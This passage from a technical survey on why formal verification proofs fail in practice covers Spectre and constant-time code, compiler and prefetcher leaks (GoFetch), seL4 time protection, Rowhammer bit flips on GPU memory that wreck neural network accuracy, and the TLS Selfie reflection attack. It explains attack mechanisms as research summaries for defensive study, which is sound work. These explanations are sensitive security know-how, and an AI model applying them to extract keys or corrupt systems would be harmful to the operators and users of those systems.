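2. The attacker supplies a value of `i` for which `a[i]` is a secret byte outside the array.
3. The processor loads the secret byte, and then a part of `b` that depends on it, before it has finished the comparison.
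4. The processor discards the results. The attacker uses cache timing to find out which part of `b` it loaded, and so learns the byte.

The bounds check works exactly as the programmer intended throughout a Spectre attack. Some other channels work only if a Trojan, a malicious program on the inside, deliberately sends the secret. Buckley and colleagues point out that Spectre attackers can assemble a Trojan from fragments of innocent code, so these channels can be exploited even when all the programs come from trustworthy people.

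### How constant-time verification works

Cryptographers had been defending their software against cache attacks for years before Spectre, with a discipline called constant-time programming. The name is slightly misleading, since the running time may depend on public information such as the length of a message. It must not depend on secrets, which leads to three rules:

- The program never branches on a secret.
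- It never uses a secret to compute a memory address.
- It never gives a secret to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands, as division often does.

To verify this, researchers extend the model with a leakage trace, which records every branch the program takes, every address it accesses and, in stricter versions, the operands of every variable-time instruction. They then prove that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same trace, whatever the secrets are. This property is noninterference with the trace as obs. Researchers don't need to know how long an instruction takes, provided that its duration depends only on what the trace contains.

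The token check that stops early fails this test because the trace ends sooner for some secrets than for others. The repaired loop reads `guess[0]`, `secret[0]`, `guess[1]` and so on through the sixteenth byte, whatever the bytes contain.

Programmers often have to replace a branch with arithmetic to obey the rules. Suppose a function returns `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. The constant-time version turns the bit into a mask, which consists entirely of ones if the bit is 1 and entirely of zeros if it is 0:

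```
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

If the mask is all ones, the first half is `x` and the second half is zero. If it is all zeros, the first half is zero and the second half is `y`. The processor performs the same operations either way.

This kind of proof is strong because it assumes an attacker who sees every branch and every address, which is more than most real attackers can see. It rules out the attack on the token check and cache attacks that exploit table lookups at secret positions. It does not cover power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. It also applies only to the version of the program in the model, which is often the source code, and only to processors whose timing depends only on the trace.

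### Leaks introduced by compilers

An ordinary correct compiler preserves a program's results, but it need not preserve the leakage trace. It can therefore replace the mask calculation, which chooses between two values, with a branch, which may be faster. This is another instance of the refinement problem, because the language definition leaves the method of calculation open and the compiler picks one whose leakage depends on the secret.

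Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often compilers introduce timing leaks into eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled each library with many versions of GCC and LLVM, at different optimisation levels, for six kinds of processor. They then ran each cryptographic function several times in an emulator with different keys and compared the sequences of branches and memory addresses. They tried to exclude leaks already in the source code. Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did.

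HACL*, whose developers had proved its source code free of such leaks, was among the libraries affected. One of its functions uses a mask to copy one of two numbers. LLVM's optimiser replaced the mask calculation with a general "select" operation, which the compiler then translated differently for each processor. Several versions of LLVM produced branches for RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors. For two other kinds of processor, some versions calculated the chosen number's address from the secret and read only that number, which breaks the rule that memory addresses must not depend on secrets.

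The Botan library's source code always adds a carry, which is either 0 or 1, to the upper half of a 128-bit number. Some compilers added a test that skips the addition if the carry is 0. The result is the same, but the running time depends on the carry.

These figures don't show how many libraries an attacker could break. Schneider and colleagues did not assess whether the leaks were exploitable, and they note that some might not be. Many of their 13,341 findings repeat the same few patterns. Most of the affected binaries were for less common processors, and the libraries' developers had not promised to support every combination of compiler and processor. But the method can also miss leaks, because it compares only eight runs per function and ignores instructions whose duration varies.

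Variable-time instructions have caused exploitable leaks. Kyber, the encryption scheme on which ML-KEM is based, divides secret-dependent numbers by a constant. At high optimisation levels, compilers usually replace this division with a multiplication and a shift, which take a fixed time. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that at lower optimisation levels compilers used a variable-time division instruction instead, which made implementations of Kyber and another scheme, HQC, exploitable. Lowering the optimisation level as a precaution would therefore have made these implementations less secure.

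Programmers can try to write code that compilers will not alter, but this is fragile. When Schneider and colleagues took a mask calculation that every compiler they tested had preserved and moved part of it into a separate function, a compiler reintroduced the leak. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) similarly warns that a compiler may translate C's conditional expression into either a safe conditional-move instruction or a branch.

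Checking the compiled program is more reliable than checking its source code. *FreeSBee* (2026) notes that source code checks are useful only under strong assumptions about the compiler, whereas checks on the binary also cover leaks that the compiler introduced. Another option is to prove that the compiler preserves the constant-time property. The 2025 paper on integrated proofs does this for a compiler that produces RISC-V machine code. Users of its results have to trust only the proof assistant and a formal description of what each RISC-V instruction does and leaks. But according to Schneider and colleagues, people rarely use special compilers against side channels, because these compilers support few kinds of processor and may require expert knowledge. Linux distributions build their packages with ordinary compilers.

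### Leaks introduced by prefetchers

Even a constant-time proof about the final machine code depends on assumptions about what the processor leaks. A prefetcher tries to load data into the cache before a program needs it. A classic prefetcher predicts the next addresses from those the program has already used, so its predictions don't depend on a secret if those addresses don't. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also uses the values stored in memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher may load the data at that address in case the program needs it next.

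Constant-time programming allows a program to load and store secrets freely as long as it doesn't use them as addresses. This reasoning fails if the hardware has a prefetcher that may use the secrets as addresses anyway.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GoFetch*, turned this into an attack on cryptographic software that follows the constant-time rules. *SplittingSecrets* (2026) explains how attacks of this kind work. The attacker sends the victim a chosen message to decrypt. During decryption, the victim's program stores one of two intermediate values, depending on one bit of the key. The attacker arranges for only one of these values to look like an address, so the prefetcher reacts only to that one. Cache timing reveals whether the prefetcher reacted, and therefore the value of the bit. The attacker then chooses another message for the next bit.

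The *GoFetch* website reports that the researchers extracted keys from four implementations running on Apple processors: OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the RSA code of the Go language, and the newer schemes Kyber and Dilithium. In December 2024 they added that they had worked out how Intel's version of the prefetcher behaves and found new ways to leak information through it. The attacks require a program on the victim's computer that can measure the state of the cache and the ability to send chosen messages, so an attacker who can only connect to a server remotely cannot carry them out.

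The programmers had followed their rules correctly. SplittingSecrets offers a defence that the compiler applies, while *SecDMP* (2026) proposes a redesigned prefetcher with a security proof. Both need an exact statement of what the hardware is allowed to reveal.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Such a statement is often called a leakage contract. The processor's designers guarantee that timing depends only on certain things, such as branches and addresses, and software developers prove that none of those things depends on a secret. If the guarantee and the proof are both correct, the program doesn't leak secrets through timing. The rules of constant-time programming are effectively such a contract, and the data memory-dependent prefetcher breaks it. The traditional description of a processor's instructions can't serve as the contract because it specifies their results but not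 their speed.

Constant-time programming also requires every program that handles a secret to follow its rules. But an operating system runs programs that nobody has checked, including some that may be trying to leak secrets. *Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) proposed that the operating system should isolate programs from one another in time, as it already does in memory, and presented a version of seL4 that does so. A security domain is a group of programs that the kernel isolates from other groups, like the partitions in the 2013 proof. Any hardware state that two domains could share must be either divided between them or reset when the processor switches from one to the other. This requires three mechanisms.

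Partitioning applies to the large caches outside the processor core. The address of a piece of memory determines which section of such a cache can hold it. The operating system can therefore sort memory into "colours", one for each section or group of sections, and give each domain only memory of its own colours. One domain then can't displace another's data from the cache. The kernel's code must be partitioned too, so each domain gets a separate copy of the kernel.

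Flushing applies to the state inside the core, such as the smallest caches and the branch predictor. These are too small to divide, or the operating system can't control which part a program uses, so it has to reset them to a fixed state at every switch.

Padding is necessary because flushing takes a variable amount of time. A cache with many modified values takes longer to empty, so the next domain could learn something about the previous one from when it starts to run. The system therefore makes every switch take as long as the slowest possible one.

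Buckley and colleagues measured a timing channel with and without separate kernel copies. A Trojan in one domain sent a 1 by making a particular system call and a 0 by doing nothing. A spy in another domain then timed the same call, which ran at a different speed if the kernel's code was already in the cache. With a shared kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per attempt, so the Trojan would need over a hundred attempts on average to send one bit. With separate kernels, the figure fell to 0.1 thousandths, which statistical noise alone would produce.

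Constant-time programming is still necessary with time protection. If a server takes longer to reject a guess with a correct first byte, an attacker can observe the delay in the server's ordinary replies, which the operating system is supposed to deliver. Buckley and colleagues therefore treat leaks from a program's own algorithm as outside the operating system's responsibility.

### Missing hardware support

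Ge found that time protection worked well on commercial x86 and Arm processors but could not close every channel, because the hardware lacked some of the necessary instructions. Sison summarises the gaps in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. None of the tested platforms could flush all the state inside the core, and in some cases the operating system couldn't turn off the feature responsible. On x86, a program could not flush the smallest cache without also flushing all the larger ones, which is too slow to do at every switch. No platform had a hardware instruction that waits until a fixed time, although Ge's software substitute worked well in measurements.

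Researchers at ETH Zürich and UNSW Sydney added an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets all the state in the core that is not part of the documented instruction set, then waits until a minimum time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction increased the chip's circuitry by only 0.4%, took no longer than flushing the main data cache, and closed every known channel of this type on that processor. By 2026, according to Sison, the group's RISC-V platform also had an outer cache that the operating system can divide into parts of different sizes and flush one part at a time. The overhead is evidently acceptable, at least for a fairly simple processor. Sison does not report that any x86 or Arm manufacturer has adopted these features.

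### The unfinished proof of time protection

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof was possible for hardware that honours the new contract. If the hardware always flushes or divides the shared state, it's enough to know which part of memory each domain uses. The proof doesn't need a model of exactly how long every operation takes, which manufacturers don't publish and which would be far too complicated to reason about.

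Buckley and colleagues made this precise. For each step of the kernel, their model keeps a set of addresses that the kernel might touch. The set may be too large but must never be too small. The central requirement is that it always stays inside the current domain's share of memory:

touched addresses ⊆ memory belonging to the current domain

If the kernel touches only these addresses, the order in which the processor accesses them doesn't matter, because the proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within the set. The approach also avoids much of the refinement problem. Touching only these addresses is a property of single runs, so it still holds when the code does something more specific than the specification. The resulting theorem is that if a kernel meets this and several other requirements, and the hardware satisfies the contract, no information passes between domains through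 the timing effects in the model.

The attempt to prove this exposed a weakness in Ge's design. All domains have to share some kernel data, and Ge's kernel read all of that data at every switch to put the cache into a known state. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this, because the result depends on the cache's rule for discarding data, which manufacturers generally don't disclose.

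Nobody has proved that seL4 meets the conditions. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) calls the central requirement an open research question. The kernel can restrict which memory ordinary programs use, but nothing in the hardware stops the kernel itself from accessing any address, so only a proof about its code can rule that out. Liang showed for a few simple functions how to carry the requirement from an intermediate version of the kernel, written in Haskell, down to the C code. The first function took about five weeks part-time and the second about one, which suggests the method becomes faster with practice. One proof about the second function was still incomplete, and Liang assumed the result for a more complicated function rather than proving it. In 2026, Sison still described the whole project as ongoing.

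The planned theorem about timing channels is also limited to a single processor core and to domains that are not allowed to communicate. If one domain can send messages to another, the time sending takes could reveal something about the receiver, and the kernel will need further mechanisms to prevent this.

### Whether a list of channels can be complete

Extending a model after each attack protects only against known channels. Murray and van Oorschot observed in 2018 that analysts could add speculative execution to their models after Spectre, but might have to add some other exotic processor feature the following year. In 2024, the GoFetch attack exploited another such feature.

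The designers of `fence.t` could see the processor's complete design, and they reset every piece of undocumented state without first working out how an attacker might use it. Buckley and colleagues can treat such state the same way in their proof by allowing a program to change it arbitrarily before the reset. A digital circuit has a finite number of registers and memory cells, so someone with its full design can list them and check that none is missing. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial processor whose design is secret. The GoFetch researchers, for example, had to work out by experiment what Intel's prefetcher does.

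Even a complete list of stored state omits some channels. Two cores that share a connection to memory can slow each other down without leaving any stored state to flush, and Buckley and colleagues avoid this problem only by assuming a single core. They also exclude temperature, power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound, because an attacker generally has to be near the machine to measure them. A list can therefore be complete for a particular circuit design, but no comparable list exists for the physical device. The seL4 project writes in its explanation of its assumptions that information-flow proofs in general "can never be absolute".

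Measurements on real hardware can expose some of what the model lacks. FreeSBee's evaluation combines a calculation of the fastest and slowest possible run with a statistical test of whether any remaining variation in measured running times is related to the secret. Such a test can reveal a leak through a feature that nobody has modelled, but only if the attack or inputs tested trigger it. Buckley and colleagues found no signal between seL4's separate kernels, but they tested one Trojan that used one system call. This is little evidence about whether a Trojan that uses a different part of the processor could send a signal.

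## Resource limits, hardware faults and interactions between components

Even a sound proof of the right property does not apply to a system in use if the system violates one of the proof's assumptions. The machine may run out of time or memory, a memory chip may corrupt data, or another component may behave in a way that the assumptions rule out.

### Time and memory limits

Many proofs establish only that if a program finishes, its answer is right. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, and a program that loops forever satisfies it trivially. Total correctness also requires the program to finish, but sets no limit on how long it takes. Users often need a stronger statement with numbers in it:

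```
partial correctness:  if p(x) finishes, its result is correct
total correctness:    p(x) finishes, and its result is correct
resource bound:       p(x) finishes within T(x) steps and S(x) bytes
```

Binary search finishes because every round shrinks the range that could contain the key. The same argument proves that a search removing only one element per round finishes, even though it could take a million rounds for a million elements. To give a useful bound on the number of rounds, the proof must show that each round of binary search removes at least half of the range, so 20 rounds are always enough for a million elements.

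Bounds on memory also depend on the compiler. Each function call in progress keeps its local variables in a block of stack memory called a frame. A program that needs more stack than the system has reserved usually crashes. CompCert's theorem relates a model of the C program to a model of the compiled one, and in both models memory is always available for a call's frame. The theorem therefore covers programs that would overflow the stack on any real machine. It would still hold if CompCert added a megabyte of unused space to every frame.

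The correctness theorem for CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, allows for limited memory. The compiled program either behaves like the source program throughout, or does so up to some point and then stops with an out-of-memory error. This is more realistic, but a compiler whose programs all stopped immediately with that error would also satisfy the theorem. Users of either compiler need a separate proof that their program fits in the available stack.

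If a program has no recursion, an analyst can add up the frame sizes along each chain of calls and take the largest total:

```
main (32 bytes) calls parse (96 bytes) and report (48 bytes)
parse calls read (64 bytes)
report calls format (256 bytes)

main → parse → read:      32 + 96 + 64  = 192 bytes
main → report → format:   32 + 48 + 256 = 336 bytes
```

This program needs 336 bytes, plus whatever interrupt handlers add if they use the same stack. For a recursive function, the analyst also has to prove how deeply it can call itself. The function that crashed Verdi's leading server called itself once per log entry, so no fixed stack was large enough.

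Call depth is easier to prove in the source code, but the sizes of the stack frames are known only after compilation. With Quantitative CompCert, a 2014 modification of the CompCert compiler, a proof about the source program bounds stack use as a sum of unknown frame sizes, and the compiler later supplies the numbers. Its developers proved that the bound still holds after compilation.

Analysts bound a program's running time by splitting it into stretches without branches, finding the most processor cycles each stretch can take, and proving how many times each can run. They then calculate the slowest path through the program. If a binary search takes at most 40 cycles to set up and 150 per round, a search of a million elements needs at most 20 rounds and so takes at most 40 + 20 × 150 = 3,040 cycles. The 150 is hard to justify because it depends on caches, branch prediction and how heavily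 other cores use the memory. Analysts therefore prefer simple processors, or accept a bound far above the times they measure.

An attacker can exploit a program that has no good bound. A hash table, for example, sorts items into buckets by a number that it computes from each item's key. Normally each bucket holds only a few items. A specification may require only that looking up a key returns the value last stored under it, and this remains true if every key lands in the same bucket. Suppose a web server stores the names of submitted form fields in such a table, and an attacker sends 100,000 names chosen to land in one bucket. The server compares each new name with all the earlier ones:

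0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99,999 = 4,999,950,000 comparisons

At 100 million comparisons per second, one request keeps the server busy for 50 seconds instead of about a millisecond. After researchers demonstrated such attacks on web servers in 2011, several programming languages added a random secret to the calculation so that attackers could not predict which bucket a key would go into. The time bound then holds only with high probability, and only if attackers don't learn the secret. A balanced search tree has a good bound for any set of keys, but is usually slower in ordinary use.

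Sometimes the specification requires a program to use a lot of memory or storage. Deflate, the format that zlib uses, can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about a thousand, so a 10-megabyte file can expand to 10 gigabytes. Such a file really does contain that much data, unlike the archive that crashed lean-zip, which only had a huge size listed in its header. A decompressor that must always return the complete original has to produce all of it. To protect a server, the specification must let the program reject files whose output would exceed a certain size.

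### Rowhammer and model weights

Proofs about software normally assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. If an instruction writes only to address w, then

for every address a ≠ w:   memory_after(a) = memory_before(a)

Rowhammer attacks break the assumption that an instruction that only reads memory leaves it unchanged. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. The chip refreshes every row at regular intervals, but if an attacker activates one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip. That row may hold another program's memory, which the attacker has no permission to write.

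*GPUHammer* (2025) described the first such attack on the separate memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs neural networks. Researchers had known of similar attacks on ordinary processors for more than a decade. The GPU's memory had a built-in defence that tracked up to 16 heavily used rows in each bank, a section of the chip, and refreshed their neighbours early. The attack overwhelmed this defence by activating 24 rows in turn. It could activate each row about 16,400 times in one 23-millisecond refresh period, and the most vulnerable cell needed only about 12,300 activations to flip. The researchers found eight vulnerable cells in four banks of an RTX A6000, but none in an A100 or an RTX 3080.

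The effect of a flip depends on which part of a number it changes. The networks in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits: a sign, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction m. For normal values, the weight is

±(1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

The highest bit of the exponent e is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all weights in practice. If that bit flips to 1, e increases by 16 and the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a weight of 0.03125 becomes 2,048. A flip in the lowest bit of the mantissa m changes a weight by less than 0.1%.

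The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker released a block of memory that contained a vulnerable cell, and the memory manager gave the block to the victim, who loaded a network into it. The attacker then flipped the bit. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly, in per cent:

| Network | Before the attack | Highest exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped |
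| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The images belong to 1,000 categories, so guessing at random would score about 0.1%. Another vulnerable cell brought ResNet50 down to 0.02%. These are the worst results of 50 attempts. Each attempt put a different weight in the vulnerable cell, and all 50 took about half an hour per network. With the cell in the table's third column, however, eight attempts were enough for an average relative loss of over 99%. Networks with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the vulnerable cells found so far lined up with their highest exponent bit.

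A theorem about one of these networks would no longer have applied after the attack, because the GPU was running a network with a different weight.

Newer attacks target more than the weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits in a GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. The attack made a corrupted entry point to another page table, then rewrote that table to gain access to all the GPU's memory. With this access, the researchers copied secret keys from a cryptographic library. They also reduced the accuracy of networks, which had been as high as 80%, to 0% by changing one branch in NVIDIA's code for matrix calculations. Checking the weights for damage would not have detected this, because the attack didn't change them.

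Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. With ECC on, the GPU stores extra bits that let it correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. This weakens the assumption from no bit flips at all to at most one in each block before the GPU corrects it. According to *GPUHammer*, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% on the A6000 and took up about 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

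*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported that ECC was not enough either. Earlier attacks had activated decoy rows, which divert the built-in defence, as often as the rows next to the target. The new attack concentrated its activations on the rows next to the target and produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. At that density, some blocks contain more than one flip. With ECC off, the researchers counted 387 double flips, which ECC could have detected but not corrected, and two triple flips, which it could have missed or "corrected" to a wrong value.

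Lin and colleagues turned on error-correcting code (ECC) memory in an NVIDIA A6000 GPU and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The GPU also took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting an error, during which the attacker's program could still use the corrupted data. They used this delay and undetected errors to take over page tables despite ECC, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence.

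These results do not show that every AI service is exposed. The attacker has to run code on the victim's GPU, and the four models in the September experiments were all workstation GPUs of the same generation with the same type of memory. GPUBreach reports no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs, which mostly use a different type. But to rely on a proof about a network, an operator has to know which memory the GPU uses, whether ECC is on, and who else can run programs there.

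### Devices that write directly to memory

Some other hardware is designed to change memory without involving the processor. A network card, for instance, uses direct memory access (DMA) to write each packet it receives straight into main memory. The driver, the program that controls the card, sets the address where the packet is written.

seL4 runs drivers as ordinary programs, so that a faulty driver cannot damage the kernel. It relies on the memory management unit, which checks every address that a program uses. This unit doesn't check the addresses that a device uses. A driver with no access to the kernel's memory could therefore tell the network card to write the next packet there. The seL4 proofs rule this out by assuming that DMA devices are either absent or well behaved. For the proofs to carry over to a machine with such devices, someone has to verify their drivers. On some processors,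 a driver can also halt the system by writing to a device register that is meant only for reading, so it needs either a proof or a verified component that checks its accesses.

Many computers have an IOMMU, a second unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. It narrows the assumption but doesn't remove it. In the final stage of the GPUBreach attack, the attacker already controlled the GPU, and the IOMMU was on. The GPU changed data it was allowed to write in memory it shared with its driver. The driver relied on that data and made invalid memory accesses in the Linux kernel, which gave the attacker full control of the computer. The IOMMU had correctly restricted the GPU to its permitted memory, but the driver also needed the data in that memory to be valid.

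### Why correct components can fail together

In a simple example of this kind of failure, two programs each have a proof that they never use more than 600 megabytes of memory. A computer with a gigabyte free can run either program alone, but together they may need 1,200 megabytes. Both bounds are correct, but they are not enough to guarantee that the computer can run both programs at once.

#### The Selfie attack

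The TLS protocol protects connections to secure websites. In one mode, the client and server identify each other by a pre-shared key, a secret they exchanged beforehand. Each accepts a connection only if the other side proves that it knows the key. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) describes an attack on TLS 1.3 that affects machines acting as both client and server.

Suppose Alice and Bob are two such machines with a shared key K:

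1. Alice's client starts a connection to Bob.
2. An attacker on the network, who does not know K, intercepts the message and sends it back to Alice's own server.
3. Alice's server recognises the key and replies with a code that only someone who knows K can compute.
4. The attacker passes the reply to Alice's client, which checks the code and concludes that it has reached Bob.
5. The attacker returns the client's final message to Alice's server in the same way, and the connection is complete.

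Alice's client is now connected to her own server. The attacker cannot read the connection, but if Alice and Bob store each other's backups, Alice might save hers on her own disk and record that Bob has it. The client and server both behaved as specified, since each accepted only a partner that knew K. Knowing K is enough to identify Bob if each machine is only a client or only a server, but not if a machine's server can answer its own client.

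TLS 1.3 was the first version of TLS whose designers worked alongside researchers who were proving its security. In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3*, Kobeissi (2019) explains why an analysis he co-wrote missed the Selfie attack. The analysis used a symbolic model, which treats encryption as an ideal operation, and a computational model, which treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power. In the symbolic model, authentication counted as correct between any holders of the key, even when a client connected to itself. The computational model gave each key to exactly one client and one server, which had the same effect as a countermeasure that the standard did not contain.

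Kobeissi thinks the practical impact is very small, because a client that receives its own messages will usually find them meaningless and close the connection. He also points out that none of the published proofs claimed to rule out such an attack. His first argument is convincing for web browsers, but less so for peer-to-peer programs, where both sides send the same kinds of message. Drucker and Gueron named peer-to-peer networks as one use of this mode.

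Later guidance on pre-shared keys by Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, in *RFC 9257*, states the missing assumption explicitly: exactly one client and one server know each key, and they never switch roles. If three machines share a key, an attacker can also redirect a connection meant for one of them to another. One remedy is to calculate a new key from K and the names of both parties:

```
Alice's client uses:    derive(K, client = Alice, server = Bob)
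Alice's server expects: derive(K, client = Bob, server = Alice)
```

If the attacker sends Alice's message back to her, the two keys differ and the connection fails. The derived keys do not protect group members from each other, because anyone who knows the common key can calculate the key for any pair of names.

#### Noninterference in connected systems

Connecting two systems can also create an information leak that neither has on its own. Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that systems that make random choices can each satisfy a natural version of noninterference but violate it once connected. An example similar to one Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990 needs only three bits and the exclusive-or operation.

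Component A picks a random bit x and sends it over a private channel. It then receives a private bit y and publishes z = x ⊕ y. Whether y is 0 or 1, z can be 0 or 1 depending on x, so an observer who sees only z learns nothing about y. Component B holds a secret bit s. It receives x privately and replies privately with y = x ⊕ s. It publishes nothing, so by itself it reveals nothing to the public.

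When A and B are connected, A publishes

z = x ⊕ y = x ⊕ (x ⊕ s) = s

Component A's random bit, x, would normally hide the private bit it receives, y, as a random key hides a message. Component B cancels this protection because it knows x before it chooses y. The definition of noninterference compared different values of y but treated each as fixed in advance.

A stronger definition requires the public output to look the same for every strategy that the private side might follow. Component A fails it, because the strategy "reply with x" always makes z equal to 0 and "reply with the opposite of x" always makes it 1. McCullough proposed another stronger property, restrictiveness, which still holds when components that satisfy it are connected. But such definitions reject some components that would be safe in the only setting where anyone uses them.

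### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving properties of a whole system from separate proofs about its components. Each component has an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G that it provides in return:

```
component 1:  if A1 holds, then G1 holds
component 2:  if A2 holds, then G2 holds
to connect:   prove that G1 implies A2, and that G2 implies A1
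```

Verifying each component on the assumption that the other keeps its guarantee avoids having to analyse every combination of the two components' states. But the argument is circular as it stands, since each guarantee depends on the other. Suppose two programs each guarantee to send a message after receiving one from the other. If each waits for the other to start, neither ever sends anything, and both guarantees still hold.

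The usual way to avoid this circularity is to argue step by step. Each component must satisfy its guarantee at the start, and must satisfy it at step n + 1 if its assumption has held up to step n. For example, if two programs repeatedly copy each other's number and both start at 0, neither number ever changes, because the first change would need an earlier one. This method can show that something bad never happens, but showing that something good eventually happens, such as a message arriving, also requires an argument that the components make progress. The same circularity arises when a neural network steers a vehicle, because its decisions affect the camera images it receives next.

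The method also requires the assumptions to cover every way the components affect each other. Two programs could still exhaust their shared memory even if proofs cover the messages between them. Matching guarantees to assumptions is enough for confidentiality only if the definition used still holds when components that satisfy it are combined, as the example with three bits shows.

Somebody also has to be responsible for each assumption that no component guarantees. TLS cannot determine how many machines have a pre-shared key, so whoever distributes the keys has to ensure that only two machines have each one. Housley and colleagues mention settings in which many small devices all share one key to communicate with a central server. A manufacturer who does this avoids managing separate keys, but removes the condition on which the protocol's authentication depends.

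### Device interrupts in seL4

Operators face a similar choice with seL4's information-flow theorem, which assumes that the kernel does not deliver device interrupts to programs. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor stop its current work and deal with a device. The kernel doesn't isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so interrupts could carry information between partitions that are not supposed to communicate.

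Without interrupts, a driver that checks its device once per millisecond may react up to a millisecond late, and uses processor time a thousand times a second even when the device is idle. Murray and van Oorschot point out that users suffer such performance losses whether or not the proof's other assumptions hold. For instance, an operator who disables interrupts but installs an unverified driver for a DMA device has a slower system and still can't rely on the theorem.

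Some operators have good reason to keep interrupts on. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which displays windows from separate networks on one screen. Trusted authors wrote all its programs, so the main concern is an accidental leak through memory, not a malicious program that signals through interrupts. If the operator enables interrupts, the information-flow theorem no longer applies to that system, even for information that passes through memory. The proof that seL4's C code implements its specification still applies, and seL4 does not necessarily start to leak.

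## Proofs about neural networks

A neural network that classifies images has no complete specification to verify, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers usually prove a more modest property, that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate.

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A certificate for an input x and a distance ε states that

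for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε:   class(x′) = class(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. A common choice of distance is the largest change in any single input number, such as the brightness of one pixel.

### Computing a certificate

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and its score for class A exceeds its score for class B by 3x − 2y. At the point (1, 1) the difference is 1, so the network picks A. The difference is smallest when x falls and y rises as far as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

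```
change of up to 0.1:    3(0.9) − 2(1.1)   =  0.5     3(1.1) − 2(0.9)    =  1.5
change of up to 0.25:   3(0.75) − 2(1.25) = −0.25    3(1.25) − 2(0.75)  =  2.25
```

If each input changes by at most 0.1, the difference stays between 0.5 and 1.5. It is always positive, so class A is certified. If each input can change by up to 0.25, class A cannot be certified, because the network picks B at (0.75, 1.25).

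Real networks have many layers. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and usually applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, layer by layer. Here is a network with one input x, two ReLU neurons and a score difference d:

```
x                      between −1 and 1
h1 = max(0, x)         between 0 and 1
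h2 = max(0, −x)        between 0 and 1
d  = 1.5 − h1 − h2     between −0.5 and 1.5
```

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation doesn't prove that d is always positive. The bound is too low because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. The true minimum of d is 0.5.

Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, h1 is 0 and d is at least 0.5. If x is at least 0, h2 is 0 and d is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the class is certified. A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron's sum is positive. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. With k undecided neurons, there can be 2ᵏ cases. The best verifiers need fewer splits because they bound each neuron with linear formulas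 instead of intervals, and they calculate many cases at once on a GPU.

### Sizes of verified networks

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the state of the art in robustness verification at networks with more than a million neurons, and describes anything beyond a few million as a challenge. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of this annual competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in the other 1,182.

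That success rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Nearly a third of them concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 tasks, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The transformers, the type of network behind large language models, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they must withstand a brightness change of one step on a 255-step scale.

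Getting certificates also means accepting lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. The table gives results as percentages of 10,000 test images from each dataset, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Correct | Correct and certified | Undecided |
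| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |

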